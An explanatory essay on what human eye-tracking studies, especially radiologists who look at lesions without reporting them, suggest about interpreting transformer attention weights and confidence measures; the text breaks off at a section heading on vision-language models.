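# What eye-tracking research on human gaze and confidence teaches about reading model attention

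## What gaze records and attention weights measure

Eye tracking measures where a person looks and for how long. Psychologists have recorded eye movements systematically since the early 1900s, at first to study reading and later to study how people search pictures, play chess, read X-rays or choose between products. Most of them are interested in eye movements only as evidence of whether a person noticed something, understood it or felt sure about it, none of which they can observe.

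Transformers, the neural networks behind almost all current language models, contain an operation called attention. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words, pieces of words, or patches of an image). For each token, it computes attention weights, numbers between 0 and 1 that determine how much information it blends in from each of the other tokens. Software can draw these weights as a heat map over a text or picture, which looks very much like a heat map of a person's gaze. *Integrating Cognitive Processing Signals into Language Models* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and Arapakis, 2025) reviews more than twenty systems that feed human eye-tracking data into language models. One of them uses gaze data to mask a transformer's attention, which improves its answers to questions about a text.

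Researchers infer people's attention from their gaze, but "attention" in a transformer is the name of a calculation. Any claim that this calculation resembles human attention needs evidence.

### How an eye tracker produces fixations

People see fine detail only through the fovea, a small region at the centre of the retina, and acuity declines with distance from the point of gaze. Hessels, Nuthmann and colleagues (2024), in *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 1*, give this as the reason people move their eyes several times a second. Fixations are the pauses in which the eye is nearly still and takes in detail. Saccades are the fast jumps between fixations, and the visual system suppresses new information during them. In reading, according to *Feedback beyond accuracy* (2022), a fixation typically lasts 200 to 250 milliseconds and a saccade 20 to 40. About one saccade in ten goes backwards,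 even in skilled readers. Across other tasks, fixations usually last 200 to 300 milliseconds.

Most current eye trackers film the eye under infrared light, work out the direction of gaze from the pupil and a reflection on the cornea, and output a gaze position at a fixed rate. A program called an event classifier must then divide these positions into fixations and saccades. Different classifiers can give markedly different counts and durations, according to *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 4* (2025). A study of dyslexia, *INSIGHT* (2025), took 250 samples a second, set the speed threshold for a saccade at 40 degrees per second, and required a fixation to last at least 50 milliseconds. The review *Data-Driven Insights into E-Learning* (2026) gives the typical minimum as 100 milliseconds, with the eye moving less than about one degree. A pause of 70 milliseconds would therefore count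 as a fixation in the dyslexia study but not under the review's typical minimum.

Dwell time is the total time the eyes spend on a region. Someone has to draw the region's border first, and for small regions the tracker's error begins to matter. When Kliegl, Olson and Davidson (1982), in *Regression analyses as a tool for studying reading processes*, recorded six people reading a Camus novel, their tracker was usually accurate to half a degree, or about one character on the screen, and was rarely off by more than three characters. The word "of" is two characters wide. (Reading researchers often prefer a narrower measure, gaze duration, which is the uninterrupted time on a single word.)

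### Where gaze and attention part

People can attend to something other than what they are looking at. For example, they can keep their eyes on a speaker's face while attending to the clock on the wall behind. Psychologists call this covert attention, and eye trackers do not detect it.

How much the gap between gaze and covert attention matters depends on the task. Keith Rayner, a leading researcher on reading, held that the two mostly coincide, and that when they don't, attention has moved ahead to where the next saccade will land. *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2* (2025) quotes his view as one side of a continuing debate. Even on his view, gaze and attention often separate briefly. *Neurophysiological constraints on the eye-mind link* (2013) lists the steps that must happen around a single 240-millisecond fixation on a word: the signal travels from retina to brain, the brain encodes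 the word's visual features, recognises the word and programs the next saccade, and attention shifts to the next word. If attention shifts before the eyes move, the reader spends part of an ordinary fixation attending to a word the eyes have not reached.

Readers also take in more than the word they are looking at. They extract information from an area that runs from 3 or 4 characters left of the fixation to 14 or 15 characters right of it. *Decision-making in information seeking on texts* (2013) uses this range to argue that nobody can say with certainty which words a reader processed during a given fixation. Readers also skip many short words without fixating them. Just, Carpenter and Woolley (1982), in *Paradigms and Processes in Reading Comprehension*, report that readers of scientific passages fixated 83 percent of content words but only 39 percent of function words such as "the" and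 "of". Kliegl and colleagues point to evidence that readers skip three-letter verbs less often than they skip "the", which would be hard to do without picking up something about the word beforehand.

People can also make the opposite error and look at something without registering it. Hessels and colleagues describe an experiment by Hooge and Erkelens in which people searched for a circle among letter Cs. On 5 to 55 percent of trials, people looked at the circle, moved on to another item, and then looked back. Apparently they had moved their eyes before they finished processing what they were looking at. Radiologists also sometimes fixate a lesion and then fail to report it.

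### The eye-mind hypothesis

Much of the case for inferring thought from gaze goes back to a theory of reading that Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter published in 1980. They claimed that readers keep looking at a word until they have finished processing it, and that the mind works on each word with "no appreciable lag" behind the eyes. Rabe, Paape and colleagues (2023), in *SEAM*, treat both statements as the eye-mind assumption, while Hessels and colleagues treat the second as a related one, the immediacy assumption. In 1982, Just and colleagues described immediacy as the proposal that people process each word as fully as they can when they reach it, without waiting for later words.

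In this theory, a reader had "processed" a word after recognising it, working out its relations to the other words in the sentence, and fitting it into what had come before. Only then did the eyes move on. If that is right, the time spent on a word measures the mental work it demanded, and Thibadeau, Just and Carpenter drew this conclusion in *Real Reading Behavior*. Their computer model of reading fetched the next word only when it had finished processing the current one. They also allowed for what they called dis-coordination of eye and mind, with skipped function words as their example.

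The supporting data came from 14 students who read 15 short passages from *Newsweek* and *Time*. Properties of the words, such as length and frequency, accounted for 72 percent of the variance in average gaze durations. These properties also affected gaze with very little delay. Just and colleagues report that a word's length and frequency explained 23.8 percent of the variance in time spent on that word, while those of the previous word explained 0.4 percent.

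Kliegl and colleagues objected that part of this pattern would appear even without any language processing. Kliegl had written a simulation that scattered fixations semi-randomly over a text, using realistic saccade lengths but no knowledge of language. Long words received more fixations simply because they were long. Averaging across simulated readers then inflated the correlation between word length and gaze duration, from .47 with two simulations to .77 with eight. Just and Carpenter had found .67 for their real readers, though they counted length in syllables, so the figures are not strictly comparable. On this argument, a gaze measure should be tested against what a reader who understood nothing would produce, rather than against zero. That seems correct, and it applies equally to attention weights.

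The hypothesis survives in a weaker form. Carpenter and Just soon relaxed it to let previously fixated words influence the current one, and later researchers often, though not always, found such spillover. An example from Rabe and colleagues shows why the strong version cannot hold. In a sentence about an attorney "whose secretary had forgotten that the visitor was important" and who "frequently complained", readers cannot finish processing "attorney" until they reach "complained" ten words later, so their eyes must leave the noun before processing is complete. They don't reliably return to it at the verb either, since readers make backward movements on only a minority of trials. *Agreement Errors Disrupt Eye Movements in Reading Only When They Are Detected* (2026) raises a related difficulty: in E-Z Reader 10, a prominent computer model of eye movements in reading, grammatical processing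 of a word often adds nothing to the time spent on it.

There is still good evidence that a word's length, frequency and predictability affect how long people look at it. Gaze tracks word recognition fairly closely and sentence-level thought much more loosely.

Some later authors have broadened the claim. Lopez (2025), in *Challenging the Eye-Mind Link Hypothesis*, a study of 31 students solving Java exercises, describes the hypothesis as the idea that fixations are "synonymous to understanding". *Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) cites the 1980 theory for "a strong relationship between eye fixations, attention, and reading comprehension", and applies that assumption to the study of neural networks. But the original assumption was about how long processing lasts, not whether it succeeds, and a reader can process a sentence and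 still misunderstand it.

### What a transformer's attention computes

A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and updates these vectors in a series of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which are units that compute their own attention weights in parallel. The computation in one head is

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are tables with one row per token. The head makes them by multiplying each token's current vector by three matrices learned in training. Each token gets a query, which the head uses when it updates that token; a key, which the head compares with other tokens' queries; and a value, which holds the content the token can contribute.

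The product QKᵀ scores every query against every key, and a score is high when the two vectors point in similar directions. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key, keeps the scores from growing with d. The softmax then turns the scores for each query into attention weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total, so every weight is positive and the weights for one query sum to one. For example, if there are two tokens with scores of 2.2 and 0, their weights are about 0.9 and 0.1. The head then multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results.

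A final matrix converts each head's output back to the format of the token vectors, and the model adds the outputs of all the heads in the layer to those vectors. The next layer starts from the updated vectors.

A heat map of attention shows the weights and leaves out the values. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, argue that this omits half of the calculation. Take the two weights above, 0.9 and 0.1, and suppose the value vectors (after the last matrix) have lengths 0.1 and 5. The contributions then have lengths

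- 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09
- 0.1 × 5 = 0.5

so the token with a ninth of the weight contributes more than five times as much. The heat map would point to the wrong token.

Kobayashi and colleagues checked how much vector lengths vary in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, using 992 extracts from Wikipedia. Within a head, the lengths typically fell within about 22 percent of their average, so the fifty-fold gap in the example is far outside the normal range, and for many ordinary words the weight is a fair guide. In the most uneven head, though, the lengths ran from 0.96 to 12.66. The weights were consistently misleading for full stops, commas and a separator token that marks the end of a passage, because BERT gives these tokens large weights but their vectors tend to be short. For the separator, weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, against −0.06 for ordinary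 tokens. Common words also have shorter vectors than rare ones, but their weights show no such pattern, so a map of weights doesn't show that BERT discounts common words.

A vector's length also doesn't show how much it affects the model's answer. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions can cancel out, and a long vector changes the answer only if later layers respond to its direction. Researchers also disagree about whether anything measured inside the attention step can explain a model's output.

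### Where the comparison breaks down

A person has one point of gaze at any moment. BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, and each of those 144 heads computes a separate set of weights for every token. An extract of average length in the Kobayashi study has 122 tokens, which produce more than 17,000 sets of weights. A single heat map of attention therefore shows either one head or an average, a choice that the record of one person's eye movements doesn't require. An average can give a middling weight to a word that gets a high weight from a few heads and almost none from the rest.

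Fixations follow one another in time, but layers are a poor equivalent because the things attended to change from layer to layer. In the first layer, position 7 holds the seventh token and little else. Several layers later it holds a mixture of that token and whatever earlier heads have moved there, so a large weight on position 7 no longer means a large weight on the seventh token. Layers also have different roles. Kobayashi and colleagues show a German-to-English translation model that has just received "a" and is about to produce "student". In the early layers its attention falls on "ein", the German for "a", and in the later ones on "Schüler", which it needs to translate next. A model that writes text does have a sequence in time, since it runs again for each new token, but each step passes through every layer.

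A saccade takes time and vision is suppressed while it lasts, and looking closely at one thing means giving up fine detail elsewhere. A long look is therefore at least weak evidence that the person found the thing worth looking at. A large attention weight, by contrast, takes the model no more computation than a small one, and softmax makes the weights sum to one even when no token is relevant. Clark and colleagues suggested in 2019 that BERT deals with this by putting the surplus weight on the separator token, as a way of doing nothing. They had found that changing the size of those weights did not affect the model's predictions, and the short vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues measured are consistent with this explanation. Researchers now use the term "attention sinks" for positions that draw large weights but contribute little content. Human gaze is partly similar, since open eyes have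 to point somewhere and a bored person's gaze still adds up to the full viewing time.

A gaze record is measured from outside the person, with some error, and misses covert attention altogether. Attention weights are exact and complete. A researcher can also change an attention weight, rerun the model and see whether the answer changes, which is a cleaner test than any possible with a person.

### Five conclusions people draw from attention

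Hessels and colleagues describe a "distance" between eye-tracking data and the theory researchers want to test with it. This distance grows with the number of extra assumptions needed to connect the two. The common conclusions drawn from "it attended to X" differ considerably in how many such assumptions they need.

- The person or model processed X. For a person, this means that the brain extracted what was there while the eyes rested on it, and the search for the circle shows that it may not have. For a model, it means at least that X's contribution was not negligible.
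- It used X, meaning that the answer depended on X. A reader can recognise every word of a passage and still answer from memory. The direct test is an intervention: hide X, or change the attention to it, and see whether the answer changes.
- It was correct. Someone can find the right evidence, rely on it, and draw the wrong conclusion from it.
- It was confident. The review *Eye Movements as a Window into Decision-Making* (2022) lists both the accuracy of a decision and confidence about it among the things that eye movements indicate. These need separate evidence, because people and models are sometimes sure and wrong.
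- It understood. This asks the most, and it is also the hardest to check, because researchers usually measure understanding by asking questions. A good guess then passes for understanding, and a careless slip for the lack of it.

Confidence, correctness and use of the relevant part of the picture do not guarantee one another. A confident answer can be wrong, and a model can answer correctly without having used the part of the picture that contains the answer.

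### Scoring accuracy and confidence

Suppose a person or a model answers five questions and states a confidence for each answer. The answers with confidence 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 are right, and those with 0.7 and 0.5 are wrong.

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, here 3 out of 5, or 0.6. Confidence is the answerer's own estimate of the chance of being right, and here it averages 0.7. Calibration is how closely the two agree. Perfect calibration means that about 80 percent of the answers given with confidence 0.8 are right, and likewise at every other level. Five answers are too few to check that, but the averages suggest that this answerer is overconfident by 0.1.

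AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) instead measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Three right and two wrong answers make six pairs, and the right answer has higher confidence in every pair except the one where it has 0.6 and the wrong answer has 0.7. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect separation.

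Average confidence and AUROC can each be good when the other is bad. If the answerer lowers every confidence by 0.1, the average falls to 0.6 and matches the accuracy, but the AUROC stays at 0.83 because the order of the confidences has not changed. If the answerer instead says 0.6 every time, the average still matches the accuracy, but the AUROC drops to 0.5.

A dwell time of 800 milliseconds is not a probability, so it cannot be well or badly calibrated until someone fits a rule that converts it into one. The same is true of an attention weight of 0.9, even though it lies between 0 and 1 and looks like a probability. AUROC needs only a ranking, so researchers can compute it for both dwell times and attention weights. But a score above 0.5 may reflect only the difficulty of the questions, if hard questions lead everyone to look longer and make more mistakes. To rule this out, researchers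 need an item-only baseline, a predictor that uses the question or text but no gaze or attention data. If adding the gaze or attention data does not improve on this baseline, the data provide no information about the person or the model beyond what the question already provides.

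## Radiologists who look at a lesion and miss it

Radiology allows a fairly direct test of whether people detect what they look at. A lesion has a definite location in the image, experts have already agreed that it is there, and the radiologist either reports it or doesn't. An eye tracker records whether the radiologist looked at it.

Radiologists fail to report up to 30 percent of tumours, fractures and other findings, according to *Perceptual enhancement of tumor targets in chest X-ray images* (Krupinski, Nodine and Kundel, 1993). For lung nodules, small round spots that may be early cancers, *Non-Conscious Detection of “Missed” Lung Nodules* (DiGirolamo, Sorcini and colleagues, 2023) puts the figure at up to 50 percent and adds that error rates are as high as they were sixty years ago. Many of the missed lesions are easy to see once someone points to them. In roughly a quarter to a half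 of misses, the radiologist never looked where the lesion was. In the rest, the radiologist's eyes went to the lesion or close to it.

### Three kinds of miss

Kundel, Nodine and Carmody worked out a way to sort misses in 1978, when they recorded the eye movements of clinicians searching chest X-rays for nodules. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, describe the categories:

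- In a search error, the eyes never fixate the lesion.
- In a recognition error, the eyes fixate the lesion briefly and move on, with no sign that the reader noticed anything.
- In a decision error, the eyes stay on the lesion for a long time, or keep coming back to it, and the reader still does not report it.

Kundel and his colleagues separated recognition errors from decision errors at a dwell time of 480 milliseconds, about two ordinary fixations. By this count, 30 percent of the misses were search errors, 25 percent were recognition errors and 45 percent were decision errors. The clinicians had therefore looked at 70 percent of the nodules they failed to report.

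The category names imply more than the data show. A reader who looks at a nodule for 600 milliseconds may have judged it harmless, as "decision error" suggests, or may have been looking at a rib that crosses it. Nothing special happens at 480 milliseconds, either. Wolfe, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *What do experts look at and what do experts find when reading mammograms?*, cite an experiment in which 300 milliseconds was enough for people to detect 85 percent of the nodules they viewed directly, so recognition often comes well before that cutoff. Gregory DiGirolamo, a psychologist who studies missed nodules, calls the threshold for conscious recognition "arbitrary" in *Eye-tracking to find missed Lung Nodules*, a project summary in CDAS, an American archive of cancer data.

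Krupinski (1996), in *Influence of experience on scanning strategies in mammography*, recorded the eye movements of three staff mammographers and three radiology residents as they searched breast X-rays for masses and microcalcifications (tiny deposits of calcium). The experienced readers tended to find lesions earlier, while the residents spent more time and covered more of the image. Readers looked for a long time at spots they reported, whether or not a lesion was there. They also looked longer at lesions they missed than at normal tissue they correctly passed over.

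Half of the experts' misses in Krupinski's study were decision errors, compared with 29 percent of the novices'. The novices made more recognition errors instead. This difference is weak evidence that experience teaches people to recognise lesions before it teaches them to judge them, because the three experts missed only eight lesions out of a possible 75, as Wolfe and colleagues point out. The experts' shares of 25, 25 and 50 percent represent two, two and four misses, so one miss more or less in a category would shift its share by about 12 points.

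Wolfe and colleagues had many more misses to classify. They tested 17 readers, most of them radiologists or residents, at a radiology conference in 2019. Each reader viewed 80 mammograms, 60 of which contained a single cancerous mass, and either clicked on a suspected mass or declared the image normal. The readers clicked on only about 60 percent of the masses, partly because the first click ended the trial and a reader who clicked on the wrong spot could not try again.

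| Study | Misses included | Search | Recognition | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kundel, Nodine and Carmody, chest X-rays | All | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Krupinski, mammograms | Experts' (eight misses) | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Krupinski, mammograms | Novices' | 29% | 42% | 29% |
| Wolfe and colleagues, mammograms | Reader called the image normal | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Wolfe and colleagues, mammograms | Reader clicked on a wrong spot | 40% | 29% | 31% |
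| Wolfe and colleagues, mammograms | All | 34% | 27% | 39% |

Wolfe and colleagues describe their result as a replication of Krupinski's, and their figures for misses in which the reader called the image normal match those for her experts exactly. Some of that is luck, because her figures come from eight misses. Among all the misses, search errors were more common than in this group and decision errors less common. This makes sense, because a wrong click could end the search before the eyes reached the mass. The more reliable finding is that in every row of the table, readers' eyes had reached between 60 and 75 percent of the lesions they missed.

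### How close counts as looking

Every share in the table depends on how close to the lesion a fixation must land to count, which the researcher decides in advance. The useful field of view is the area around the point of gaze within which a person can detect a target. It has no fixed size, and it shrinks when the target is small or faint or when other shapes crowd around it.

Wolfe and colleagues counted a fixation as a look at the mass if it landed inside a box drawn around the mass or within 1.5 degrees of its centre. (A degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length.) Other studies support a larger radius. Kundel's group found in 1987 that people detected nodules well from up to 3.5 degrees away. Carmody's group flashed chest X-rays for 300 milliseconds, about the length of one fixation, and found that detection fell by half when the nodule was 5 degrees from the point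 of gaze. The review *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance in lung cancer detection* gives 5 degrees as the outer limit for chest X-rays. A circle with that radius has about eleven times the area of Wolfe and colleagues' circle.

There is even less evidence for CT. Radiologists read a chest CT scan by scrolling through a stack of cross-sections, and it is unclear whether a field measured on flat images applies. For this reason, *Distraction in diagnostic radiology*, a study of how interruptions affect CT reading, used 2.5 degrees, half the earlier figure. The earlier figure was a diameter of 5 degrees, while the review's was a radius of 5 degrees, so two papers that both use "5 degrees" can differ fourfold in the area they count as seen.

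The choice of radius can change how a researcher classifies a miss. Suppose a reader misses a nodule after two fixations near it, one of 250 milliseconds at a distance of 1 degree and one of 300 milliseconds at a distance of 3 degrees. If only fixations within half a degree count, this is a search error. If the radius is 1.5 degrees, the first fixation counts and the miss is a recognition error. If the radius is 3.5 degrees, both fixations count, for a total of 550 milliseconds, and the miss is a decision error. Widening the radius can only move misses in this direction, from search to recognition to decision errors, so a statement such as "half of all misses are decision errors" means little without the radius.

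Wolfe and colleagues found borderline cases among the search errors. In these, the eyes never came within 1.5 degrees of the mass, but they passed so close so often that, by the researchers' model, the chance of having seen it was near 100 percent.

Comparisons of coverage between conditions are more reliable than absolute amounts. Wolfe and colleagues estimated how much of each image a reader had covered, first assuming that the chance of noticing a target fell with distance from the point of gaze. They repeated the estimate assuming a flat 70 percent chance within a 5-degree radius, and again assuming that the reader noticed everything within a 2-degree radius. The estimated coverage changed, but the pattern across conditions did not. Readers covered least when they found the mass, since they could then stop. When they missed a mass and called the image normal, they covered about as much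 as when there was no mass, so these misses apparently did not result from giving up too soon.

### Looking near a lesion without processing it

People do not seem to process everything inside their useful field of view. Wolfe and colleagues examined each fixation before the eyes first reached the mass and checked where the eyes went next. When the mass was only 2 degrees away, the next saccade went to it about 30 percent of the time. Even on trials where the reader eventually found the mass, at least one of the next three saccades landed on it only about 60 percent of the time after fixations 2 to 3 degrees away.

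Both figures are well above what the researchers got when they substituted a randomly chosen mass location from another image, so the readers were picking up something about the mass. Wolfe and colleagues think people sample what lies around the point of gaze, like someone who picks a few apples from a tree and moves on to the next. If anything, longer fixations were less likely to be followed by a saccade to the mass.

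Wolfe and colleagues take another possible explanation from the psychologists Hulleman and Olivers. In a hard task, the useful field may shrink to the size of the fovea, which would leave a mass 2 degrees away outside it. The two explanations differ about what happens around the fovea, but both imply that a fixation near a lesion is weak evidence that the reader processed it.

In *Characterizing search, recognition, and decision in the detection of lung nodules* (2015), Rubin, Roos and colleagues had 13 radiologists read 40 lung CT scans. The researchers had inserted 157 artificial nodules, each 5 millimetres across, at random places in the scans. They counted any part of the lung within about 3 centimetres of the gaze as searched, which is generous for a nodule that size. On average, the radiologists searched only 27 percent of the lung, in a little over three minutes per scan. The part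 each radiologist searched contained between 86 and 143 of the nodules.

The radiologists made 992 correct detections, and in 990 of them the nodule was within the 3-centimetre limit. So a radiologist whose eyes never came near a small nodule almost certainly did not report it. Looking near a nodule is much weaker evidence that the radiologist did report it, since individual radiologists detected between 47 and 82 percent of the nodules that had been near their gaze.

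These totals also show roughly why nodules were missed. Thirteen radiologists each searched for 157 nodules, for a total of 2,041 chances to find one, and they found 49 percent. Wu and Wolfe report that, on average, 75 percent of the nodules were inside the searched part of the lung. So around half of the missed nodules had been near the gaze and half had not. Never looking therefore caused a larger share of the misses here than in the flat X-rays, as Wu and Wolfe suspected it would when there is so much more to search.

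The radiologists' eyes came near 75 percent of the nodules. Since the researchers placed the nodules at random, a gaze unaffected by them would have come near about 27 percent. The difference suggests that something about the nodules drew the radiologists' eyes from a distance. Even so, the radiologists failed to report about a third of the nodules their eyes had come near.

People can also detect that something is wrong without looking at it. Wu and Wolfe describe experiments by Karla Evans and colleagues, who showed radiologists a mammogram for as little as a quarter of a second, too briefly for a deliberate eye movement. The radiologists could tell abnormal cases from normal ones at better than chance, but they did no better than guessing when asked to mark the most suspicious place. They even had some success with images of a healthy breast from a woman who had cancer in the other one,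 where there was no lesion to fixate. A gaze record could not have shown what they noticed, because they were responding to the general texture of the tissue.

### The gorilla in the lung

In 2013, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe published the best-known demonstration that people can look at something in a medical image without noticing it. They asked 24 radiologists to search lung CT scans for nodules and inserted a picture of a gorilla into the last scan. The gorilla was about 48 times the size of an average nodule and extended over five slices. Twenty of the radiologists (83 percent) did not report it, and eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had fixated on or near it.

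According to Wu and Wolfe, the radiologists spent nearly six seconds on average on the slices that contained the gorilla, and 329 milliseconds looking at the gorilla itself. Under Kundel's scheme, most of these misses are recognition errors. Psychologists call it inattentional blindness when someone who is busy looking for one thing fails to notice another in plain view. Nodules are small, white and round, so a radiologist looking for them has little reason to notice a large black shape.

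Radiologists have objected that gorillas do not occur in lungs, so missing one is weak evidence about missing a disease. Later studies partly answer this objection. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review, found five papers on radiology, and in some of them the unexpected object was clinically relevant, such as a large breast mass. Imaging Technology News (2020) reported that when Drew's group used real abnormalities in a follow-up, experts again missed seemingly obvious ones. But the mammogram study is stronger evidence that fixating on something does not guarantee detecting it, because its readers missed what they had been told to look for.

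### What a long look predicts

Radiologists often look at lesions without reporting them, but they look at these lesions for longer than at normal tissue. Krupinski and colleagues summarise earlier chest X-ray studies by their group in which readers spent an average of 2.76 seconds on tumours they reported, 2.44 seconds on tumours they missed, and 0.51 seconds on tumour-free areas they correctly did not report. Readers had looked directly and extensively at about 65 percent of the missed tumours.

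On these averages, dwell time separates tumours from normal tissue quite well, but it hardly separates the tumours that readers reported from the ones they missed. Someone who had only the gaze record could guess that there was something at the spot, and would have little idea whether the radiologist had come to the right conclusion about it. (Vision-language models that attend to the right part of an image and still answer wrongly pose a similar problem.)

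*Non-Conscious Detection of "Missed" Lung Nodules by Radiologists* (DiGirolamo, Sorcini and colleagues, 2025) argues that some part of the visual system detects nodules that the radiologist never becomes aware of. The researchers tested six radiologists, with an average of nine years' experience, and six people with no medical training. Each person searched 18 chest CTs, nine of which contained a total of 16 nodules. The researchers compared looks at missed nodules with looks at the same locations in normal scans. They also measured pupil area, which grows with physiological arousal.

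| | Missed nodules | Normal tissue | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, dwell time | 228 ms | 175 ms | .005 |
| Radiologists, pupil area | 1,446 pixels | 1,349 pixels | .04 |
| Untrained people, dwell time | 197 ms | 180 ms | .64 |
| Untrained people, pupil area | 1,426 pixels | 1,714 pixels | .23 |

The six radiologists missed 59 percent of the nodules, or roughly 57 misses in total. They looked at the missed nodules 53 milliseconds longer than at normal tissue, and their pupils were about 7 percent larger. The untrained people showed no reliable difference, and DiGirolamo and colleagues conclude that radiology training produces the effect.

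Training plausibly matters, but the evidence for this is thin. One group of six showed a significant difference and another did not, which doesn't establish that the groups differ from each other. "Detection" may also be too strong a word. Blood vessels seen end-on look a lot like nodules, and a trained observer might look longer at anything small, white and round. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to compare missed nodules with harmless lookalikes, because ordinary tissue is too easy to distinguish from nodules.

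The effect is also far smaller than in the chest X-ray studies, where radiologists looked at missed tumours for almost two seconds longer than at normal tissue. All the average dwell times in the CT study are shorter than an ordinary fixation of 250 milliseconds. An average difference of 53 milliseconds can be real but of little use for judging any one look, because fixations normally vary by more than that.

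In their 2023 abstract, DiGirolamo and colleagues reported that a machine-learning program located 78 percent of the missed nodules using only the eye-movement and pupil data, without the CT image or the radiologist's report. The abstract gives no false-alarm rate, which matters because a program that flags enough places will find most nodules by accident.

In *Comparison of eye position versus computer identified microcalcification clusters on mammograms*, Krupinski and Nishikawa used a detection program that had the image but no gaze data. It found 83 percent of the true clusters, with one false alarm for every two images. The 78 and 83 percent are not comparable because the tasks are different, but they show that the item-only baseline for gaze data in radiology should be a program that has seen the image.

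In the mammogram study, Wolfe and colleagues measured how long readers took on an image and how often they got it right. The correlation between the two was −0.82 when they compared images and 0.08 when they compared readers. Slow responses went with errors because some images were hard for everybody, and slow readers were no less accurate than fast ones.

A long look is also a less useful warning when lesions are rare. Krupinski's readers looked for a long time at harmless spots that they wrongly reported, so lookalikes attract long looks too. In breast screening, about 3 to 5 women in a thousand have cancer. Suppose a system flagged every spot that a radiologist looked at for more than a second but didn't report, and that this produced one flag on normal tissue for every two women. It would raise about 500 false flags per thousand women, at most five of whom have a cancer that the radiologist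 could miss. In the mammogram study, three in four images contained a mass, so a long look would have seemed much more informative there than it would be in a clinic.

With those reservations, a long look at an unreported spot is a reasonable cue to look again. In the older X-ray studies, readers looked at missed tumours almost five times as long as at normal tissue. But a short look doesn't rule out a miss, since about a quarter of misses in Kundel's and Wolfe's studies followed a look of less than half a second.

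### Showing readers their own gaze

People have little idea where they have looked. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment in which people viewed a scene for three seconds and then clicked on 12 places they thought they had fixated. They were no better at this than at guessing where someone else would have looked. Wu and Wolfe distinguish two things an eye tracker could show a radiologist: a region the radiologist has not looked at, and a spot the radiologist looked at for a long time but did not report.

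Showing people which regions they have not looked at has mostly failed to help them search. *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* (Drew and Williams, 2017) reports six experiments in which 109 people searched for a faint coloured oval or rectangle hidden in outdoor scenes or, in one experiment, in artificial textures resembling a mammogram. In the first three experiments, people could press a key to tint either the areas they had looked at or those they had not. In the fourth, a grey mask covered the whole picture and faded only where they looked. In the last two, people gave an answer, saw the ten areas they had looked at the least, and could then change their answer.

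Only the fifth experiment produced a reliable benefit. It disappeared when Drew and Williams repeated the procedure with more frequent targets, and they regard it as a false positive. The feedback had highlighted the target's location on only about 8 percent of the trials that had a target, and people did no better on those trials than on the others. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, gave people similar information while they searched for targets present in only 10 percent of displays, and also found no overall improvement.

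None of these people were radiologists reading scans, so the results might not transfer to a clinic. The mammogram data suggest that they would, at least in part. When Wolfe's readers missed a mass and called the image normal, they had looked at as much of the image as they did when it really was normal, and there was little left to send them back to. Drew and Williams also point out that their feedback could only have prevented search errors. Showing people which areas they haven't looked at doesn't help if they have already looked at the target and failed to recognise it.

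In 1990 Kundel, Nodine and Krupinski tracked readers' eyes as they searched chest images. A computer then drew a circle 5 degrees across around each place they had looked at for more than a second, and the readers looked again. According to Krupinski and colleagues, detection performance rose by 16 percent. Correct reports of tumours increased by 20 percent and false reports fell by 27 percent, compared with a second look without circles. The fall in false reports rules out the possibility that the circles merely made readers more willing to report a tumour.

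This doesn't conflict with the null results of Drew and Williams, since the circles marked places that readers had already examined and so could address recognition and decision errors. It is less clear that the gaze data caused the improvement. In a second trial, published in 1991, the same researchers circled likely tumour sites regardless of where the reader had looked, and performance rose by 21 percent.

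Krupinski and colleagues then investigated why a circle would help, in an experiment that is also one of the cleanest tests of whether looking at a tumour is enough to detect it. They used 40 chest images, half of which contained a very subtle simulated tumour. Five radiology residents each fixated a location marked by two lines on a blank field. A chest image then appeared for 200 milliseconds, too short for an eye movement, and the resident rated how likely it was that the location contained a tumour. In half the trials, the image had a circle around the location. Tumour-free images had circles too, so the circle did not reveal whether a tumour was present.

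The researchers scored the ratings by AUROC. When the residents searched freely for 15 seconds with no markings, they scored 0.50, which is chance. With the location marked in advance, they scored 0.61, and with the circle added, 0.77. Detection differed substantially between these two brief conditions, even though the residents were already looking at the right place in both. In a follow-up with four residents, extending the view from 200 milliseconds to two seconds improved the score by only about 0.03.

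Krupinski and colleagues think the circle helps by shutting out distracting anatomy around the spot, so that the reader can put the faint features of the tumour together. But residents were less likely to detect a tumour just outside the circle than one inside it, so a circle in the wrong place can draw attention away from the lesion. A system can use long dwell times to decide where to put the circles without knowing where the tumours are. However, because the 1990 and 1991 trials were separate, they don't show whether a reader's gaze is a better guide to placing the circles than a program that examines only the image.

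## Models that attend to the right region and answer wrongly

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and writes an answer. Usually a vision encoder turns patches of the image into vectors, which a language model processes as tokens alongside the tokens of the question. The language model's attention heads therefore assign weights to patches of the image. Researchers can check whether the large weights fall on the evidence region, the part of the image that contains the information needed to answer the question.

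Models often attend to the right region even when they answer wrongly. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) concludes that models frequently perceive the evidence and then fail to use it. Gaze records alone could not support the same conclusion about radiologists who looked at a nodule and didn't report it, because the records could not show whether the radiologists had recognised it.

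### Attention to the evidence in wrong answers

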